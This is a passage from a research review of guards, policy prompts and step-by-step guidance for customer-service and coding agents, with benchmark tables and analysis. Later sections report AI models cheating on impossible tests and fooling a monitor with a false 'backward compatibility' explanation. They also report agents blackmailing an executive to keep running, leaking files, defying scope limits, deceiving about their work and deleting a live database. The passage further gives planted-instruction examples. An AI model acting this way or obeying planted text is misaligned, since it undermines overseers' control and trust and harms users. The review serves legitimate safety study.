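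The extra text had a surprisingly large effect on how many attacks succeeded. If the guard had refused every call it judged unsafe, a shorter message shouldn't have let nearly four times as many attacks succeed, unless the agents found other routes that the guard missed. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take the feedback into account, which limits the protection. This suggests that the guard's refusals didn't always stop the agent, and that some of the protection depended on whether the agent followed the advice.

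*LEANGUARD* provides a cleaner comparison because its guard applied the same binding rules with and without feedback. After a bare denial, the agent learned only that the harness had not run its call. With feedback, it also learned which rule the call had broken and received a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Five Qwen models attempted 278 customer-service tasks once in each condition.

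| Result across all five models | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls, including repeats | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later completed properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Agents repeated blocked calls less often when they received feedback. The difference was clearest for Qwen3.5-2B, which made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions without feedback and 144 for 104 with it. Agents given feedback also recovered more often by completing the missing step and trying again. If feedback had no effect, a difference this large in the recovery rate would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

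The evidence that feedback helped agents finish their tasks is weaker. The overall gain of two percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Four of the five models improved, by 2.2 to 5.8 points, while the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. The feedback probably didn't cause that fall. Of the 43 tasks that this model completed only in the condition with bare denials, 35 involved no denials in the feedback condition, so the agent received no feedback on them. With one attempt per task and a simulated customer who may respond differently each time, some tasks will inevitably succeed in one condition and fail in the other.

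The recovery rate may have stayed low because some calls broke rules that no retry could satisfy, such as a ban on cancelling non-refundable tickets. In those cases, the best result is for the agent to stop trying and tell the customer. The recovery rate doesn't count this as a success, but the drop in repeated calls suggests that feedback helped there too.

### When a reason is not enough

An agent may read why a call failed and still not work out what to do instead. *MENTOR* (2026) describes this problem with an earlier guard, DynaGuard, which explains its refusals but has no record of the calls it has already blocked. The agent repeats a call, receives the same explanation, and may continue until it has used up its budget. MENTOR instead names a specific call that the rules would allow, either a missing earlier step or a corrected version of the blocked call.

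These dead ends are harmful when the agent was right to attempt the call. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested a guard that sometimes held back permitted calls until the agent completed a step such as getting the user's explicit confirmation. In 1,242 harmless episodes, the guard blocked 322 calls that the task authorized. Of these, 175 went through later in the episode, but the guard never approved the other 147. Those 147 calls came from 101 episodes, and the agent failed in 100 of those episodes.

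The wording of a refusal may also influence what the agent tries next. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that the wording of a search tool's refusal to return results affects whether the agent declines to answer. If a call is blocked only because the agent hasn't looked up the order, replying "access denied" instead of "look up the order first" may cause the agent to fail the task with no gain in safety.

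Software can sometimes find the exact correction without a model. *LEANGUARD* searched for small changes that would make a denied call acceptable, such as refunding a customer to the original payment method instead of a different one. It found a permitted correction for 88 of the 252 denials caused by the values in the call, usually within a few milliseconds. The search ran only after the episodes had ended, so no agent received its suggestions. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction by itself, and it completed the task in 16 of them. It completed the task in only seven of the other 66 cases. An agent that finds the right call by itself is probably doing better in general, so this difference doesn't show that supplying the correction would have helped the agent complete the other tasks.

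## Policy text, action guards and step-by-step guidance on the same tasks

A block with an explanation corrects an agent only after it has tried something forbidden. Guidance can also come earlier, as a policy in the agent's system prompt or an instruction for the next step. Several experiments have compared these kinds of guidance with action guards on the same tasks.

### A policy in the prompt and a separate guard

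*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated applications with rules such as a cap on transfer size or a ban on touching other users' records. The main test has 535 episodes where the request leads to a violation and 535 where the policy permits the request. Every violation uses a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so a guard can't catch it just by checking the tool's name.

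| Who applied the policy | Violating episodes in which a forbidden call ran | Permitted episodes with a refusal or block |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Claude Sonnet 5 without the policy) | 98.50% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt | 14.77% | 8.79% |
| Guard: Qwen3-14B, untrained | 19.63% | 3.55% |
| Guard: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.47% | 5.23% |
| Guard: Qwen3-14B, trained on similar cases | 8.22% | 7.48% |

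Shang and colleagues built the violating episodes from requests that had already led Sonnet 5, without the policy, to make a forbidden call. The 98.5% was therefore bound to be close to 100% and doesn't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary use. The fall to 14.77% is more informative, since it means that reading the policy was enough to prevent about 85% of the violations, although the agent also refused some permitted requests.

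A separate guard isn't always better than putting the policy in the agent's prompt. Before training, the Qwen3-14B guard missed more violations than Sonnet 5 committed with the policy in its prompt. After ten rounds of training, the guard missed 44, while Sonnet 5 committed 79. The guard also blocked 40 permitted requests, against 47 for Sonnet 5, but that difference could easily be chance.

Some of the gap depends on how strictly the guard blocks calls. The trained guard sometimes flagged a call as needing verification without blocking it. If the harness had blocked every flagged call, only 2.99% of violating episodes would have gone through, but 12.52% of permitted episodes would have included a block.

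The guard and the agent also had different jobs. The guard judged a fixed set of calls that Sonnet 5 had proposed without seeing the policy. When Sonnet 5 had the policy in its prompt, it chose its own calls and could revise them. For example, if a user asked it to transfer $600 and the limit was $500, it could offer to transfer $500 instead. Shang and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks the agent completed in either setup.

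They also didn't test the policy and the guard together, though a careful developer would probably use both. If their mistakes were independent, about 1.2% of violations would get past both, and about 16% of permitted requests would be refused by at least one. The true share of missed violations would probably be higher, because a call that looks acceptable to an agent that has read the policy may well look acceptable to a guard too.

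A guard trained in one environment can also work poorly in another. On 180 cases from a different simulated environment, the trained guard missed only 2 of 90 violations but blocked 43 of 90 permitted calls.

A guard could detect each of these violations from a single call, given the policy and the current state. Many company policies instead set out a procedure, such as identifying a customer and getting their consent before changing a booking. Whether a call follows such a policy depends on what has already happened in the conversation.

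### Three ways to enforce a procedure

τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the *LEANGUARD* experiments, covers an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agent always has the company's policy in its system prompt, and another model plays the customer. In some tasks the customer wants a change that the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse. In others the policy permits the change and the agent has to make it correctly.

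Suppose a customer asks for a seat on flight HAT136 from New York to Los Angeles, and the agent immediately calls `book_reservation`. Before booking, the policy requires the agent to identify the customer, offer travel insurance, and get an explicit "yes" to a summary of the booking. ToolGuard, PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide would each handle this differently.

ToolGuard runs code that a language model wrote from the policy. The code can check the call's arguments, such as the number of passengers, and look up records, but it doesn't have access to the conversation. It returns a fixed error message when it blocks a call.

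Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, found that 29 of the airline's 43 rules depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups. A booking that the customer has confirmed can produce exactly the same call as one that the customer hasn't, so a check that sees only the call must treat them alike. If p(H, A) is the probability that call A complies with the policy after history H, then hiding the history adds at least this much to the check's average squared error:

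$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p(H,A)\mid A)\right]$$

If half of a set of identical booking calls follow a "yes", p is 1 for those calls and 0 for the rest. The variance of p is 0.25, which is the mean squared error from giving every call a 50% chance of being compliant. More computation on the call itself can't reduce this error.

Code can still enforce a rule about consent if other software turns the conversation into a record that the code can check. *LEANGUARD* requires a confirmation tied to the exact change, and 338 of the calls it stopped were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed. In the experiments, a separate model produced these confirmations from the conversation and sometimes got them wrong, so the code could apply the rule exactly and reach the wrong decision.

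Whenever the agent proposes a call that would change something, PolicyGuard has a second model read the whole conversation and compare the call with the policy and a checklist. The second model either allows the call or blocks it with up to three sentences of advice. Here, the advice might be to offer insurance and ask the customer to confirm the summary. This is an explained block, since PolicyGuard checks every new attempt.

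PolicyGuide, which the same researchers describe in *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), starts before the agent proposes a change. GPT 5.4 first converts the policy into a workflow graph, in which each node is a step and the links show what can follow it. The airline's graph has 158 nodes. Whenever the customer sends a message, a second model, called the verifier, does the following:

1. It lists the customer's open requests and finds each one's last recorded position in the graph.
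2. It moves through the steps that the agent has completed and stops at the first incomplete one.
3. It writes an instruction for that step, which the harness inserts before the agent responds.

Ordinary software stores each request's position, so the verifier doesn't have to work it out every time. The verifier accepts facts only from tool results, but accepts consent and preferences from the customer's messages.

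In the flight example, the first instruction is to ask for the customer's ID, and the next is to look up their account. Later instructions cover the flight search, payment, baggage, insurance and final confirmation. The verifier authorizes `book_reservation` only after these steps, and on the next turn it checks that the booking succeeded.

PolicyGuide also intercepts the first unauthorized change after each customer message and runs the verifier again to produce a correction, but it lets further changes through until the customer sends another message. Kang and colleagues tested this gap by forcing retries from 13 saved points in conversations. All 130 calls went through when they forced ten retries at each point, and so did all 13 when they switched to a different unauthorized tool. The interception is therefore advisory, though the test doesn't show how often an agent would retry by choice.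 In *AgentLTL*, agents rarely retried identical calls.

### Refusing forbidden changes and completing permitted ones

Kang and colleagues compared the three systems with an unguarded agent, using GPT 5.4 as the agent and as the second model where there was one. They ran each task four times. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of Pass^k is

$$\text{Pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

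averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds three times out of four scores 0.75 on Pass^1 but zero on Pass^4.

The airline results include 24 tasks with a forbidden change and 26 with a permitted one.

| System | Forbidden changes, Pass^1 | Forbidden changes, Pass^4 | Permitted changes, Pass^1 | Permitted changes, Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.865 | 0.750 | 0.433 | 0.192 |
| ToolGuard | 0.969 | 0.875 | 0.212 | 0.192 |
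| PolicyGuard | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.442 | 0.192 |
| PolicyGuide | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.587 | 0.346 |

On permitted changes, ToolGuard has the same Pass^4 as no guard, but less than half the success rate on a single attempt. With or without ToolGuard, the agent completed five tasks on all four attempts. On the other 21 tasks, it succeeded in about 25 of 84 attempts without ToolGuard and about 2 of 84 with it, so the agent was more consistent with ToolGuard partly because it failed these tasks almost every time.

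In the earlier study, Kang and colleagues found that ToolGuard blocked 74% of the changes GPT 5.4 proposed, while PolicyGuard blocked 44%. ToolGuard also lengthened conversations about permitted changes by an average of 5.8 turns, compared with 3.8 for PolicyGuard, probably because its fixed error messages led the agent to retry without knowing what was missing. ToolGuard harmed Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger agent on these tasks, even more. It lowered Pass^4 across all airline tasks from 0.720 to 0.580, whereas PolicyGuard raised it to 0.780.

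PolicyGuard was better than PolicyGuide at preventing forbidden changes but worse at completing permitted ones. That fits their designs, because a guard that acts only on proposed changes can't help an agent that never proposes the right one. But the Pass^4 differences come from only two forbidden tasks and four permitted ones. The same pattern appeared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while with Sonnet 4.6 the two systems had identical Pass^4 scores on both kinds of task. Guidance may be less useful when the agent can already work out the steps.

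Across the three domains, PolicyGuide raised mean Pass^4 from 0.42 to 0.62, but the gain was very uneven.

| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide | PolicyGuide's gain over no guard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 | 0.160 (0.020 to 0.300) |
| Retail | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 | 0.018 (−0.070 to 0.105) |
| Telecom | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 | 0.421 (0.316 to 0.526) |

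About 70% of the average gain came from telecom. The retail gain was only two tasks out of 114. Both that gain and PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard on airline tasks could easily be due to chance. The average of 0.62 is therefore a poor guide to how much a shop would gain from PolicyGuide.

### Mistakes that never reach the guard

Telecom differs from the other domains because much of its policy concerns the order of steps. Kang and colleagues classed 27 of its 50 rules as requiring one action to follow the outcome of another, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 for the shop. Many of the repairs also happen on the customer's phone, so the agent can only tell the customer what to do.

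Suppose a customer can't send picture messages. The support manual requires the agent to check phone service first, then mobile data, and only then the settings for picture messages. If the agent begins by telling the customer to reset those settings, it breaks the procedure without making a tool call, so PolicyGuard has no call to inspect.

Kang and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They treat a conversation as valid if the agent can still complete it in a way that follows the workflow G. A first deviation is an action that turns a valid conversation into an invalid one. D_G is the set of first deviations that could occur, and C_S(G) is the set that a checking schedule S would examine before they took effect. Assuming that the check never makes a mistake and that its refusals bind, it keeps every conversation valid if and only if

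$$C_S(G)=D_G$$

An empty conversation is valid. If the schedule covers every first deviation, the check blocks each one before it happens, so the conversation stays valid after every step. If the schedule misses one, some conversation can reach that point and the agent can take the wrong step. A later block may prevent further harm, but it can't restore the order, just as no later step can repair a violated safety property in Schneider's sense.

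A guard that checks only database changes therefore works perfectly only if every first deviation is a database change. That may be true for a rule such as "check the order's status before cancelling it", because the agent can do the check at any time before the cancellation, but it isn't true of the phone company's support manual.

The theorem supports checking more kinds of action. It doesn't support preferring guidance to blocking, and in fact assumes that refusals are binding. A guard that inspected every message and tool call before it took effect would also satisfy the coverage condition, although it would need many more model calls.

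PolicyGuide doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either. The agent can ignore its instructions, its verifier can be wrong, and it normally runs only when the customer sends a message, so an agent that takes several actions in a row may deviate between checks. PolicyGuide had 18 failures in 160 telecom runs. In eight of them, the agent said it needed to transfer the customer to a person but didn't do so before the next check. In the other ten, the verifier told the agent to transfer the customer when the policy still included a repair to try.

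### Customers who give false information

Kang and colleagues tested whether a customer could get a forbidden change by lying, for instance by claiming to meet a condition for a refund. They used CRAFT, a set of 20 airline tasks in which a model plays a persuasive customer who makes false claims. They ran each task four times and counted an attack as successful if it led to the forbidden change.

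| System | Attack success rate | Successful attacks in 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.200 | 16 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.125 | 10 |
| PolicyGuide | 0.087 | 7 |

PolicyGuide had the lowest rate, but it differed from PolicyGuard by only three runs, which could easily be due to chance. Its advantage over the unguarded agent is more convincing but still uncertain, because the 80 runs cover only 20 tasks.

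Both systems probably gain much of their resistance from the same rule, which requires the second model to verify the customer's factual claims with tools, but this doesn't always work. In a separate test reported by Kang and colleagues, customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request. An agent with PolicyGuard handled 21 forbidden airline tasks correctly on all four attempts, down from 24 without the false claim. The unguarded agent handled 18 in both cases.

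PolicyGuide's interception also worked only once per customer message in the CRAFT runs, so if a customer got the agent to retry an intercepted change, the second attempt could have gone through. Kang and colleagues don't report whether any of the seven successful attacks happened this way.

### How much of the gain came from the text

PolicyGuide adds a second model, a stored record of progress, instructions at each customer turn, and the interception, so its gains can't be attributed to the instructions alone. Two reduced versions help separate these effects. One puts the workflow graph in the agent's prompt and removes everything else. The other keeps the verifier and its instructions but gives the verifier the original policy without the graph.

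| Version | Airline Pass^4 (50 tasks) | Retail Pass^4 (40 tasks) | Telecom Pass^4 (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded agent | 0.460 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
| Verifier without the graph | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.350 |
| PolicyGuide | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

Putting the graph in the prompt barely improved success on airline and telecom tasks and considerably reduced it on retail tasks. A long procedure may distract an agent even when it is entirely correct, as the repeated rules did in Serval's counting experiments. On telecom, Kang and colleagues also gave the same workflow to FlowAgent, a system that adds code to control the order of tool calls. Its Pass^4 was 0.350, only one task better than the graph alone.

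Comparing PolicyGuide with the verifier without the graph gives better evidence of the instructions' effect, because both versions add a second model that runs at the same moments. On telecom, the graph nearly doubled Pass^4. The graph also affects which calls PolicyGuide intercepts, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the text's effect. But many telecom repairs involve no agent call to intercept, so better instructions probably explain much of that gain. The retail figures are weaker evidence, because PolicyGuide solved six more of these 40 tasks than the unguarded agent but only two more of the full 114.

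Measuring success by the final result can also miss a change in how the agent worked. For the telecom tasks, two of the researchers independently wrote rules for the required order of steps, then compared them and agreed on a final version. They counted a run as valid only if it reached the right result and passed every applicable check.

| Version | Right result (of 160 runs) | Right result by a valid procedure |
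|---|---|---|
| Unguarded agent | 79 | 28 (17.5%) |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 (13.1%) |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 78 | 63 (39.4%) |
| Verifier without the graph | 104 | 68 (42.5%) |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 (56.2%) |

PolicyGuide did best, while PolicyGuard did no better than having no guard, as expected from the coverage theorem. The row with the graph in the prompt is the most useful for judging text alone. Agents given the graph reached the right result almost exactly as often as unguarded agents, but more than twice as many of their runs followed the procedure.

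Among runs that reached the right result, 81% followed a valid procedure with the graph in the prompt, compared with 63% with PolicyGuide. This doesn't make the prompt the better system, because PolicyGuide reached the right result in 64 more runs, and those may have been harder. But a developer who cares mainly about procedure still has reason to consider the prompt, even though it barely changed Pass^4.

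Kang and colleagues found similar evidence about action guards when they had GPT 5.4 review its own proposed changes. The harness returned each change to the agent with the policy and PolicyGuard's checklist, and asked it to check again. This raised airline Pass^4 from 0.460 to 0.500, compared with 0.580 for PolicyGuard, so a reminder at the moment of decision gave about a third of the improvement. The rest came from a separate model making the decision, from that model's specific advice, or from chance, since the gap between 0.500 and 0.580 is only four tasks.

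Kang and colleagues didn't test PolicyGuide with only its interception switched off, so it's unknown how much of the gain depends on stopping a call.

The full system is also much slower and more expensive than adding text to a prompt. The verifier runs about 7 to 11 times per conversation and costs between $0.34 and $0.56. A retail conversation took 194 seconds on average with PolicyGuide and 35 without it. A smaller verifier might reduce the cost, but when Kang and colleagues used GPT 5.4-mini for PolicyGuard's checks, they saved only about 13% per run, and airline Pass^4 fell from 0.580 to 0.520.

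## When the instruction conflicts with the goal or may be forged

A reminder can correct an agent that has lost track of a rule, but it does less for one that still has the rule in view and can reach its goal more easily by breaking it. Suppose a user forbids an agent to edit test files, and 50 steps later the agent edits auth.test.ts. If the instruction had faded, a reminder would have restored it. If the agent weakened the test because every permitted fix had failed, a reminder would have repeated a rule it was already weighing against its goal. Either problem can cause goal drift, and the edit alone doesn't show which one occurred.

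A rough formula shows how much the cause matters. Let r be the probability that the agent takes the rule into account when it chooses an action. Let b₀ be its chance of breaking the rule when it doesn't take the rule into account, and b₁ its chance when it does. Then

$$P(\text{violation})=(1-r)\,b_0+r\,b_1$$

Suppose r is 0.6 and b₀ is 50%. If b₁ is 5%, the agent breaks the rule 23% of the time, and a perfect reminder, which raises r to 1, cuts this to 5%. If b₁ is 40%, the same reminder only lowers the rate from 44% to 40%. To lower it further, the developer has to change how the agent resolves the conflict or remove the forbidden option.

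### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately creates this kind of conflict by changing the tests for existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. The tasks come from two benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, where the agent writes a single function, and SWE-bench, where it fixes a bug in a real project with many files. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, so a test might require a function that detects prime numbers to reject 7. The "conflicting" version adds a copy of a test with a different expected value, so the same call has to give two different answers. A solution that follows the written instructions fails in both versions, so every pass is a case of cheating.

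The models all date from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of conflicting ones, even with the strictest prompt the researchers had found. It cheated on only 2.9% of one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Models cheated more on SWE-bench tasks whose original versions were easier, so a lack of ability probably wasn't the main cause.

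Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four included "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS" in capitals, but they handled the conflict differently:

- Prompt A asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible.
- Prompt B asked it only to follow the specification.
- Prompt C also asked it to point out flawed tests, and stated that a correct solution mattered more than passing them.
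- Prompt D told it to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the problem, and not shape its code to pass.

GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, both cheated more than 85% of the time with prompts A and B. With prompt D, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The stricter wording made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original tasks.

The ban on modifying tests had no effect here because the agents had no tools and couldn't modify them anyway. They cheated in other ways, such as writing code that recognized a particular test. Prompt D explicitly banned this and also gave the agent something else to do. Because it made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

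### Limiting access to the tests

Wording had a much smaller effect on SWE-bench, where agents could run commands and edit files. There, the researchers also tried restricting access to the tests and letting the agent end the run by flagging the task for a person.

| Change | Cheating on conflicting SWE-bench tasks | Honest work on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% | Not reported |
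| Read-only tests | Stopped cheating by edits, but not by other methods | Similar to full access |
| Hidden tests | Near zero | Worse |
| Option to flag the task and stop | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | Slightly worse |

Hiding the tests worked because an agent can't tailor its code to a test it hasn't seen. But tests also help an honest agent find its mistakes, which is probably why honest work got worse.

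Read-only access to the tests avoids that drawback but leaves other ways to cheat. It worked well for models like Claude Opus 4.1 that cheat mainly by editing tests, and less well for OpenAI's models, which used a wider range of methods. For example, one test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrote a new type of value that counts as equal to any string, so both checks passed without any change to the test file. Blocking edits enforces "don't change the tests", but software can't easily check the developer's real rule, "don't cheat".

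The option to flag the task may have helped because it removed a contradiction between the prompt and the harness. The strict prompt already instructed agents to stop when they found a flawed test, but the harness responded to each failed submission with feedback and waited for another attempt. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, but also cheating from 33% to 38%. So feedback that helps an honest agent recover can also make an agent more likely to cheat when there is no honest solution. Blocking an action with an explanation that always ends in "try again" could have the same effect.

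Claude models asked to detect cheating from the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had passed an impossible test by making a program prefer an outdated setting that it had been told to replace. It described this as backward compatibility, and the monitoring model accepted the explanation. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

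### Prohibitions against blackmail and spying

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether prohibitions prevent more serious harm. Models worked as email agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, an agent could keep itself running by blackmailing an executive, and in another, it could leak confidential files to a competitor. Explicit instructions against such acts made them less common but didn't eliminate them. The models dated from mid-2025, and the researchers designed the scenarios to create a conflict, so the results don't show how often agents would do this in ordinary work.

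*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran both scenarios on a small scale and got mostly refusals. Every model clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, the models refused when they used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When they used a longer, narrative style, they often ran out of space before deciding, though they seemed to be heading towards refusal. There were too few harmful acts to show whether a prohibition works better on newer models. The scenarios had also been public for about a year, so some models might have recognized them.

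### Newer models that went beyond their instructions

One case suggests that capable models still override instructions during real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions instead and submitted them as a pull request (a proposed change to a public code repository). OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other contestants had already seen the new method and used it in their own entries.

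It is unclear whether this model forgot the instruction or gave more weight to completing the contest's steps. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept a model aligned for longer, which suggests forgetting. But the model also spent about an hour working towards the public submission, while earlier models had given up on it when they met obstacles. A reminder at any point in that hour might have been enough if the model had forgotten the instruction, but if it was determined to finish every step, it would have weighed the reminder against that aim.

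OpenAI paused access to the model, then retrained it and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI gives no figures, and the replays didn't always lead to the same actions as before.

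Two months later, OpenAI abandoned the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for a similar reason. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story from September 2026, the model had problems with "scope authorization". It continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

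Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a tradeoff in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI wants a model to stay within its scope but also to keep going when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness but had become worse at staying in scope. This may be one reason better models don't automatically need fewer limits, since a model that gives up at the first obstacle rarely reaches the point where breaking a rule would help it.

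Tests of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by the UK's AI Security Institute give clearer evidence that forgetting isn't always the cause. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model sometimes attacked targets even after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. In some runs, it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. A reminder of the scope in those runs would have repeated what the model had just written.

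The institute tested the model with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. A more specific instruction might have helped in the runs where the model argued that nothing explicitly forbade the action.

Technical barriers also failed at several AI companies in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A developer therefore can't assume that a block will hold just because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

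### Agents that don't realize a rule applies

An agent can also remember a rule, intend to follow it, and break it because it doesn't know what its action will do. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* that this is common in real incidents. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the reported cause.

One was a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. In the rebuilt version, the agent has to fix a bug in a project whose tests use the same database as the live website. Running the tests is a normal part of fixing a bug, but here it deletes the live records. Current models deleted them in about half of their sessions. In the control version, where the tests used a temporary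 database, none of the 15 sessions lost any records.

Across all the rebuilt incidents, five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. The researchers then tried adding text after each tool output. Restating the rule left most of the harm in place, presumably because "don't change live data" doesn't tell an agent that the tests will change it. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests delete the live database, reduced harm for all five models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 2% of runs still caused harm. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%, so the warning's content made the difference, and not just the interruption. (These rates are far above 18% to 33%, so this test probably used incidents that the models usually got wrong.)

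A note that stated only the underlying fact also failed to prevent most of the harm. If an agent reads that the tests use the live database, it still has to work out that running them will delete records. The successful warning stated the consequence explicitly.

Wang, Alam and colleagues knew about each hazard because the incident had already happened. A developer could write similar warnings for known dangers in a project, but those warnings, like OpenDev's detectors, depend on somebody foreseeing the problem. Asking the user to confirm prevented all harm in some of Wang, Alam and colleagues' tests. In practice, though, the user has to notice the danger, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions.

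### Which text the model should obey

Of the 72 incidents in that collection that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In the rebuilt versions, those without an attacker also caused more harm than those with planted instructions, for all five models. Planted instructions are still relevant to reminders because both reach the model as text in the same context.

Suppose a harness adds "Do not push to the main branch" after the contents of a web page. Whoever controls that page could have written "The user has approved pushing to main" in the same style, so the model has to decide which sentence came from the developer. If it trusts both, an attacker can give it orders, but if it distrusts both, it ignores the developer's reminder too.

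Developers address this by training models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks text by its source and tells the model which instruction wins when two conflict. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) sorts the message types of several common model services into three levels:

$$\text{tool} < \text{user} < \text{system}$$

The upper two levels broadly match the system and user roles. The tool level covers files, web pages, command output and anything else a tool returns. This text stays at the lowest level even if the service delivers it inside a user message.

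Under this ranking, the same reminder has different authority in different harnesses. Pydantic AI's fixed reminders are at the system level, and OpenDev's are at the user level. When Vectara attaches a reminder to a tool result, a model could reasonably treat it as tool text. If a user asks an agent to push to main and a reminder forbids it, Pydantic AI's reminder should override the request. OpenDev's ranks equally with the request, and Vectara's ranks below it. OpenDev uses the user role to get the model's attention, but that may give the reminder less authority.

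### How well models follow the hierarchy

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured this on 32 model configurations. In some scenarios, the system prompt set a rule, such as a ban on the word "example", and the user challenged it, for instance by asking for "a couple of examples". In others, the user asked for something harmless, such as a summary of recent emails, and a tool result contained an instruction to do something else, such as answer in another language.

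On average, models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user over tool text only 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and a model that did well on one kind of conflict didn't necessarily do well on the other. When the system prompt conflicted with the user, models were worst at following limits on which tools they could call. A harness can easily enforce those limits, so developers have little reason to rely on text instructions for them.

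When instructions appeared in tool text, models were better at refusing unauthorized actions than at ignoring instructions that changed the content or language of their answer. The 69.6% average therefore doesn't mean that nearly a third of planted instructions would cause a dangerous action. Each scenario had only one user message, so the benchmark doesn't show how well models follow the hierarchy over a long conversation.

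Some scenarios added a warning to the system prompt that tool output was untrustworthy. The warning helped some models, depending partly on how the planted instruction arrived. It could also make a model ignore genuine reminders in tool results, which the benchmark doesn't measure. A model that ignored every instruction in a tool result would get a perfect score on these conflicts and do fine on the control tasks, where the tool results contain no planted instructions. A developer who warns the model about tool output and then attaches reminders to that output is giving contradictory guidance.

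*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that ignoring all lower-priority text isn't good instruction following, because such text may help with the user's task. The speedrun's request for public submissions, for example, was a legitimate instruction that most contestants should follow, and a model could follow it without breaking the hierarchy if the user had set no limit. But OpenAI's instruction to post only to Slack removed that permission for this run. The model therefore has to consider both where an instruction came from and whether it is authorized for the action at hand.

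### Making a genuine reminder believable

Anthropic recommends writing the text that hooks insert into Claude Code as factual statements, such as "The deployment target is production" or "This repo uses `bun test`", instead of commands. Text that reads like a system command from outside the conversation can trigger Claude's defences against planted instructions. Claude may then show the text to the user instead of acting on it. This matters particularly for hooks that fire around a tool call, because Claude Code places their text next to the tool's result, where a planted instruction would also appear.

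Anthropic hasn't published a test of this advice, and many of the reminders that worked in experiments were commands. The replicated incidents suggest that a reminder can follow the advice without becoming weaker. For example, "Running these tests deletes the live database" is a factual statement that names both the hazard and the consequence. It gives the model a reason to stop that it can check for itself, whereas "SYSTEM: do not run the tests" requires the model to trust whoever wrote it. Some rules, such as an arbitrary preference for where to post results, are hard to state as facts.

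A label can also help, but only if attackers can't copy it. The odds that a labelled message is genuine are

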